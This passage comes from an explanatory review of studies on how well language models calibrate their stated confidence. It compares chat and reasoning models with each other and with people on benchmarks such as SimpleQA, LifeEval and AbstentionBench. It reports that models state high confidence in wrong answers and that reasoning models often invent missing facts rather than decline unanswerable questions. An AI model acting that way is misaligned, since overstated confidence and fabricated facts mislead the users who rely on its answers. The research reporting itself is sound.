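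The team tested 12 models on SimpleQA, MedQA's medical exam questions, and 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. The closest thing to a comparison of generations is between GPT-4o, from 2024, and GPT-oss, an open OpenAI model from 2025 with about 120 billion parameters. The table's estimates of mean confidence are again the sum of accuracy and ECE.

| Test | Model | Accuracy | ECE | Estimated confidence | BAS |
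|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | 21.4% | 0.705 | 92% | −1.30 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-oss | 12.0% | 0.585 | 71% | −0.66 |
| AIME | GPT-4o | 11.7% | 0.738 | 86% | −5.06 |
| AIME | GPT-oss | 75.0% | 0.072 | 82% | 0.57 |

The two improvements have different causes. On AIME, GPT-oss was about as confident as GPT-4o but solved far more problems. On SimpleQA, it was right less often than GPT-4o and still had a lower ECE, so it must have stated lower confidence. This is one of the few cases where higher accuracy cannot explain a newer model's lower calibration error. But GPT-oss is not GPT-4o's successor, and a gap of nearly 60 points between confidence and accuracy is still very large.

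On MedQA the two models were equally accurate, at 91%, and both were well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.035 or less. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports that older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, also stated more than 80% confidence on MedQA questions whether or not they were right, with a median of 100% for GPT-3.5. A newer model could therefore become well calibrated on these questions by getting about nine in ten right, even if it still stated high confidence whether or not it was right.

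As in Lee's experiment, the results depended heavily on the prompt. When Wu and colleagues asked for three possible answers with a probability for each, and kept the most probable one, GPT-4o mini's score on SimpleQA rose from −3.86 to −0.42 and GPT-oss's from −0.66 to −0.22. The gap between the models shrank from 3.20 to 0.20. Much of GPT-oss's advantage was specific to the ordinary prompt, although that prompt is closer to how people use chatbots.

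Wu and colleagues also corrected the stated confidence afterwards, using questions with known answers to learn the real success rate for each stated percentage. This lowered GPT-4o mini's ECE on SimpleQA from 0.886 to 0.036, but raised its score only to 0.001, when a user who rejected every answer would get zero. The corrected confidence closely matched the model's low success rate, but it was almost no help in choosing which answers to accept.

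### Chatbots and people

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with people on tasks that included two forecasting tasks. In the first, ChatGPT-3.5, Google's Bard and 502 people predicted American football games over the last weeks of the 2023 season. In the second, ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 106 people predicted the winners of nine Oscars the day before the ceremony. In a third task, two later chatbots and a group of people guessed what 20 quick sketches showed. After each set of answers, both the chatbots and the people estimated how many they had got right, without knowing the results.

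| Task | Respondent | Right | Estimated right | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | People | 60.6% | 58.7% | −2 |
| Football | ChatGPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 67.1% | +1 |
| Football | Bard | 56.7% | 65.7% | +9 |
| Oscars | People | 41% | 48% | +7 |
| Oscars | ChatGPT-3.5 | 58% | 65% | +7 |
| Oscars | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 68% | 68% | 0 |
| Sketches | People | 62% | 64% | +2 |
| Sketches | ChatGPT-4 | 62% | 80% | +18 |
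| Sketches | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5% | 72% | +67 |

The chatbots were about as well calibrated as people on the forecasts, and better on some measures. They were worse on the sketches, and doing the task did not make their estimates more accurate. Gemini 1.5 Flash predicted that it would recognise about 10 of the 20 sketches. It recognised fewer than one on average, but afterwards estimated that it had recognised more than 14. People's estimates became slightly more accurate after the task.

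*AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the university's own article about the work, by Bittel, correctly notes that the team collected data over two years on continually updated chatbots and so found overconfidence in different models over time. But the table cannot show a trend, because the tasks changed together with the models. Read as a history of Google's chatbots, it would show overconfidence of 9 points, then none, then 67. The last figure mostly reflects how bad Gemini 1.5 Flash was at recognising sketches.

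Forecasts have an advantage over the other tests because no model can have seen the answers in training when it makes its prediction. But researchers can't fairly give the 2023 football games to a model released in 2026, which may have learned the results. To compare generations on forecasts, they would have to give old and new models the same events before those events happen. Cash and colleagues also had few forecasts from each chatbot, at most ten weekly rounds of football and 15 attempts at the Oscars, so a repeat would need many more questions to detect a modest change in overconfidence.

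## Reasoning models compared with ordinary chat models

Since late 2024, many new releases have been reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer. If a test finds a 2025 model less overconfident than a 2023 one, the cause may be the reasoning rather than the newer generation. In direct comparisons, reasoning models have usually stated better calibrated confidence than chat models. But they are still overconfident on hard questions, and some have become less willing to decline questions that have no answer. None of these comparisons measures the calibration penalty.

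### LifeEval

Michael and colleagues compared five models marketed as reasoning models with six chat models on six question sets. They preregistered their main analyses. Across all the sets, they report mean confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%. Weighting the paper's detailed results by the number of questions lowers these figures to 81% and 72%, but the gap is still nine points.

They designed one of the sets, LifeEval, to vary the difficulty of a question without changing its subject. The prompt gives an American's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states how likely its guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables give the true probability. For a guess of *k* years and a margin of *r* years, it is

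$$P = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i,$$

where *S<sub>i</sub>* is the chance that the person lives to age *i* and *q<sub>i</sub>* is the chance that someone who reaches age *i* dies at that age. An ordinary test shows only whether each answer was right or wrong, but LifeEval gives the exact chance of success on every question. Accuracy in the table is the average of these chances. Even the best possible guesses would average only 56.8%.

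| Model | Type | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Hard-easy slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.092 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.029 | 0.189 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Reasoning | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.053 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Reasoning | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.040 | 0.180 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.063 | 0.327 |
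| GPT-4o | Chat | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.604 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.098 | 0.192 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Chat | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.124 | 0.782 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 48.4% | 59.9% | 0.142 | 0.941 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 | 0.874 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Chat | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 0.996 |
| Mean, reasoning | | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.037 | 0.168 |
| Mean, chat | | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.150 | 0.732 |

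The reasoning and chat models were almost equally accurate, so accuracy cannot explain why the chat models' mean ECE was four times as high. The mean correlation between confidence and true probability was also much higher for the reasoning models (0.94) than for the chat models (0.48).

### The hard-easy effect

The last column measures the hard-easy effect, in which overconfidence grows with difficulty. With a margin of one year, the 11 models stated 34.2% confidence on average and had a 9.6% chance of being right. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5% and had a 92.0% chance. Confidence rose by 46 percentage points between the two margins, compared with 82 for accuracy.

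Michael and colleagues favour regression to the mean, an explanation that psychologists have proposed for people. Difficulty affects accuracy directly, but it affects confidence only through the model's imperfect estimate of how hard the question is. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right and 30% of hard ones, and cannot tell the two kinds apart. If half the questions are easy, its best policy is to state 60% confidence every time. Its ECE is then zero, yet it is 30 points underconfident on the easy questions and 30 points overconfident on the hard ones. A hard-easy effect can therefore occur without any general bias towards high confidence.

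The slope shows how much overconfidence rises as questions get harder. Difficulty is 1 minus the best achievable chance of success, so a model that guesses well loses about one point of accuracy for each added point of difficulty. If its confidence falls by β points, its overconfidence rises by 1 − β, which is the slope. The reasoning models had a mean slope of 0.168, so their confidence fell by about 0.83 points for each added point of difficulty. The chat models' confidence fell by about 0.27 points, and Claude 3 Haiku's hardly changed.

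### Limits of the LifeEval comparison

Some of the reasoning models may have remembered the life tables. Michael and colleagues used another model to check the written reasoning, and it found clear use of specific actuarial values in about 71% of responses from DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50% of those from o3. Among responses with no sign of the tables, mean ECE was 0.044 for reasoning models and 0.133 for chat models, but at most 45 questions remained for each of those three models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives better evidence because it had an ECE of 0.037 on 692 questions that it answered with no sign of using the tables.

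The division into reasoning and chat models is also doubtful. On LSAT-AR, a set of logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, DeepSeek R1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got at least 95% right. So did Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study counts as a chat model. The two Claude Sonnet models, counted as reasoning models, got only 42% and 45%, not far above the 29% to 38% of the other chat models. Flash and both Sonnets can run with or without extended reasoning, so the study probably ran Flash with it and the Sonnets without it. Moving Flash to the reasoning group and the Sonnets to the chat group changes the mean ECE to 0.046 for reasoning and 0.129 for chat. The reasoning group still has the lower mean, but the Sonnets' low ECE suggests that a model can be well calibrated on LifeEval without long reasoning.

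The advantage of reasoning models is smaller on most of the other question sets. The table shows the average of the published results for each group, using the study's own labels.

| Question set | Accuracy, reasoning | Accuracy, chat | ECE, reasoning | ECE, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LifeEval | 54% | 53% | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 75% | 45% | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| HaluEval (rating a given answer) | 52% | 52% | 0.15 | 0.20 |
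| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 85% | 80% | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 97% | 92% | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| SciQ (school science) | 97% | 95% | 0.06 | 0.07 |

The large difference on LSAT-AR comes from accuracy, since the reasoning models' mean confidence was slightly higher there (86% against 82%). On HaluEval, where about half of the supplied answers were false, Claude Sonnet 4's confidence in them averaged 96%, and its ECE was the highest of all 11 models. Both groups were underconfident on the two easiest sets. On SciQ, o3's stated confidence was 83% and its accuracy was 98%. It was similarly underconfident on easy mathematics in Scale AI's test.

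### The same models with and without reasoning

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with chat models from the same four families, on six question sets. Each model worked through the question, then assessed its confidence and chose one of ten levels. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on ECE, Brier score and AUROC.

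The most useful results come from two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder NonambigQA, because reasoning barely improves accuracy on them. The table shows three of the pairs.

| Chat model and reasoning model | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Instruct, R1-Distill-Qwen | 71.8%, 72.7% | 0.129, 0.042 | 51.7%, 49.1% | 0.297, 0.195 |
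| GLM-4, GLM-Z1 | 81.4%, 82.4% | 0.084, 0.029 | 64.0%, 57.0% | 0.246, 0.209 |
| EXAONE 3.5, EXAONE Deep | 71.5%, 68.7% | 0.130, 0.104 | 51.1%, 45.2% | 0.302, 0.288 |

On NonambigQA, all three reasoning models were less accurate than their chat counterparts but had a lower ECE, so they must have stated lower confidence. Their mean confidence, estimated as accuracy plus ECE, was 7 to 13 points lower.

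Yoon and colleagues then used GPT-4.1 to remove parts of the reasoning written by one model, R1-Distill-Qwen, and asked that model for its answer and confidence again.

| Reasoning left in | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 72.7% | 0.042 | 49.1% | 0.195 |
| All except phrases such as "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 50.0% | 0.262 |
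| Only steps that support the final answer | 73.1% | 0.161 | 50.0% | 0.341 |
| None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 45.7% | 0.359 |

Switching off the reasoning sharply raised expected calibration error (ECE), while accuracy changed by only three points. Reasoning without rejected alternatives or changes of direction was about as bad for calibration as no reasoning. The model seems to base its confidence partly on the doubts in its own text, so removing them makes it overconfident.

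Ordinary chat models can also become better calibrated with this kind of reasoning. When Yoon and colleagues put three examples of it in the prompt, GLM-4's ECE on NonambigQA fell from 0.338 to 0.126, while its accuracy rose by less than three points. The two other chat models they tested also improved, but by less.

### High confidence in wrong answers

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results for four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The models often stated more than 85% confidence even when they were wrong.

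The models were well calibrated on MMLU and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and got over 90% right on both. They were poorly calibrated on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, on StrategyQA, which requires several unstated steps of inference, and on SimpleQA. Mei and colleagues conclude that the models are well calibrated on recall and poorly calibrated on questions that need expertise. But SimpleQA tests recall, and the models got less than 40% of it right, so accuracy explains the pattern better.

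The correlation between ECE and accuracy supports this. Across the five question sets, it was −1 for Gemini and nearly as strong for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. As on Humanity's Last Exam, a model that always states the same high confidence would produce this result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a weaker correlation of −0.69 and was the best calibrated of the four overall, so it probably adjusted its confidence more to the questions.

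Mei and colleagues found that reasoning models are overconfident, but they tested no chat models and so could not show which kind is more overconfident. Their findings therefore do not contradict those of Yoon and colleagues. Even R1-Distill-Qwen, which was better calibrated than its chat counterpart, rarely stated confidence below 55%. Wang and colleagues found that newer open models also tended to state high confidence.

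### Longer reasoning

Mei and colleagues also ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On GPQA, accuracy rose by an average of 10.8 points from low to high effort, and ECE fell by 5.5. If the models were overconfident throughout, their mean confidence also rose, by about 5 points, and ECE fell only because accuracy rose more. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE increased.

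Mei and colleagues looked separately at questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these is zero, so ECE equals the model's mean confidence. As reasoning effort increased, it rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude, so extra reasoning made the models surer of wrong answers as well as right ones. The researchers suggest that longer reasoning reinforces the original mistake. They note that people also become more confident when they have more time to think, even if their answers stay the same.

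Checking the reasoning in a new session had mixed effects. In one example, the check lowered a model's stated confidence in a wrong date for an artwork from 75% to 20%.

Asking the second session to look for flaws improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident. Yoon and colleagues found no reliable gain from adding the word "Wait" to the end of a model's reasoning to make it continue. They conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than its length.

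Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, reach a more negative conclusion using a different kind of measure. They showed Gemini 2.5 Flash statements from UN climate reports and asked it to predict whether the scientists had rated their confidence in each one as low, medium, high or very high. As the model's reasoning allowance grew from zero to 384 tokens, its overestimate of the scientists' confidence rose from 6% to 21.3%. On a similar task about causes of cancer, it rose from 15.6% to 35.6%.

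The model was rating the strength of scientific evidence, not its own chance of being right, so it could overrate the evidence while still assigning low confidence to its own prediction. Accuracy on the climate statements also didn't decline steadily with longer reasoning. It was 41.7% with no reasoning, peaked at 45.0% with a small allowance of reasoning tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and was back at 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576.

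### Questions that have no answer

Reasoning training seems to make models worse at declining questions they shouldn't answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some rest on a false premise, and others leave out a necessary fact, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give a dog. A response counts as abstaining if it expresses uncertainty, points out the problem or says "I don't know".

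The team compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were built from: DeepSeek's R1 distillation of Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1, made from Qwen2.5 32B. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. They did worse even on mathematics and science questions with missing information, where they often invented the missing facts. Giving s1.1 more tokens for reasoning made it more accurate on answerable questions, but it abstained no more often, and sometimes less. Changing o1's reasoning effort setting had mixed results.

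Kirichenko and colleagues also tested versions of Tülu 3, an open model, from each stage of its training. Supervised tuning and DPO increased abstention on most kinds of question. RLVR then reduced it, which is consistent with right-or-wrong rewards encouraging guessing. But the two reasoning models were trained mainly to imitate written reasoning, so such rewards did not affect them directly. The test also forced a final answer after 4,000 tokens of reasoning, which may have cut off some models before they reached a conclusion.

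The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have an internal sense of whether a problem is solvable but fail to decline the unsolvable ones. However, *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), which analysed 15,282 reasoning texts from 15 models, found that reasoning training made models acknowledge uncertainty more often, but that doing so often had no relation, or a negative one, to whether the answer was right.

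Reasoning does not always harm abstention. *TRAPSBench* (2026) tested models on questions about videos, some of them unanswerable. Reasoning raised the abstention rate by 4 to 13 points in one pair of models and lowered it in another. The paper attributes this contrast to how developers trained the models to reason.

### Why the results differ

Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning helped, while Kirichenko and colleagues found that it did harm. The choice of models does not easily explain this disagreement, since both teams tested an R1 distillation, an existing open model that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning. The tasks differed more. Yoon's team asked answerable questions and told the model to state its confidence, and with some models they inserted text that made it assess its confidence first. In AbstentionBench, Kirichenko's team gave the model only the question. A reasoning model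 may therefore express uncertainty when asked for a confidence score but not in an ordinary reply.

The tests also differ in whether a model can tell from the question how hard it is. A LifeEval prompt states the margin of error, so a model can work out its chance of success from what it knows about lifespans, whereas a SimpleQA question includes no such information. On LifeEval, o3's confidence changed about 81% as much as difficulty did. Between school mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam, it changed only 38% as much as accuracy did. After Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with a reward for calibration, its confidence differed between two mathematics tests by about a quarter as much as its accuracy did, which is no better than the chat models managed on LifeEval.

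### Separating reasoning from generation

Some models let users turn reasoning off, so researchers can compare ordinary chat behaviour across generations. Yoon and colleagues report results for Qwen2.5 and for Qwen3 with reasoning turned off, both with 32 billion parameters, although they did not set out to compare generations.

| Model | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
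|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 71.8% | 0.129 | 0.769 | 51.7% | 0.297 | 0.720 |
| Qwen3, reasoning off | 71.1% | 0.207 | 0.650 | 51.1% | 0.403 | 0.572 |

The newer model was almost exactly as accurate as the older one, but its ECE was higher on both question sets and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well. This comparison covers only one model family at one size, on two sets of factual questions. Yoon and colleagues report that Qwen3 was much better calibrated with reasoning on, so whether Qwen seems to have become more or less overconfident between these generations may depend on that setting.
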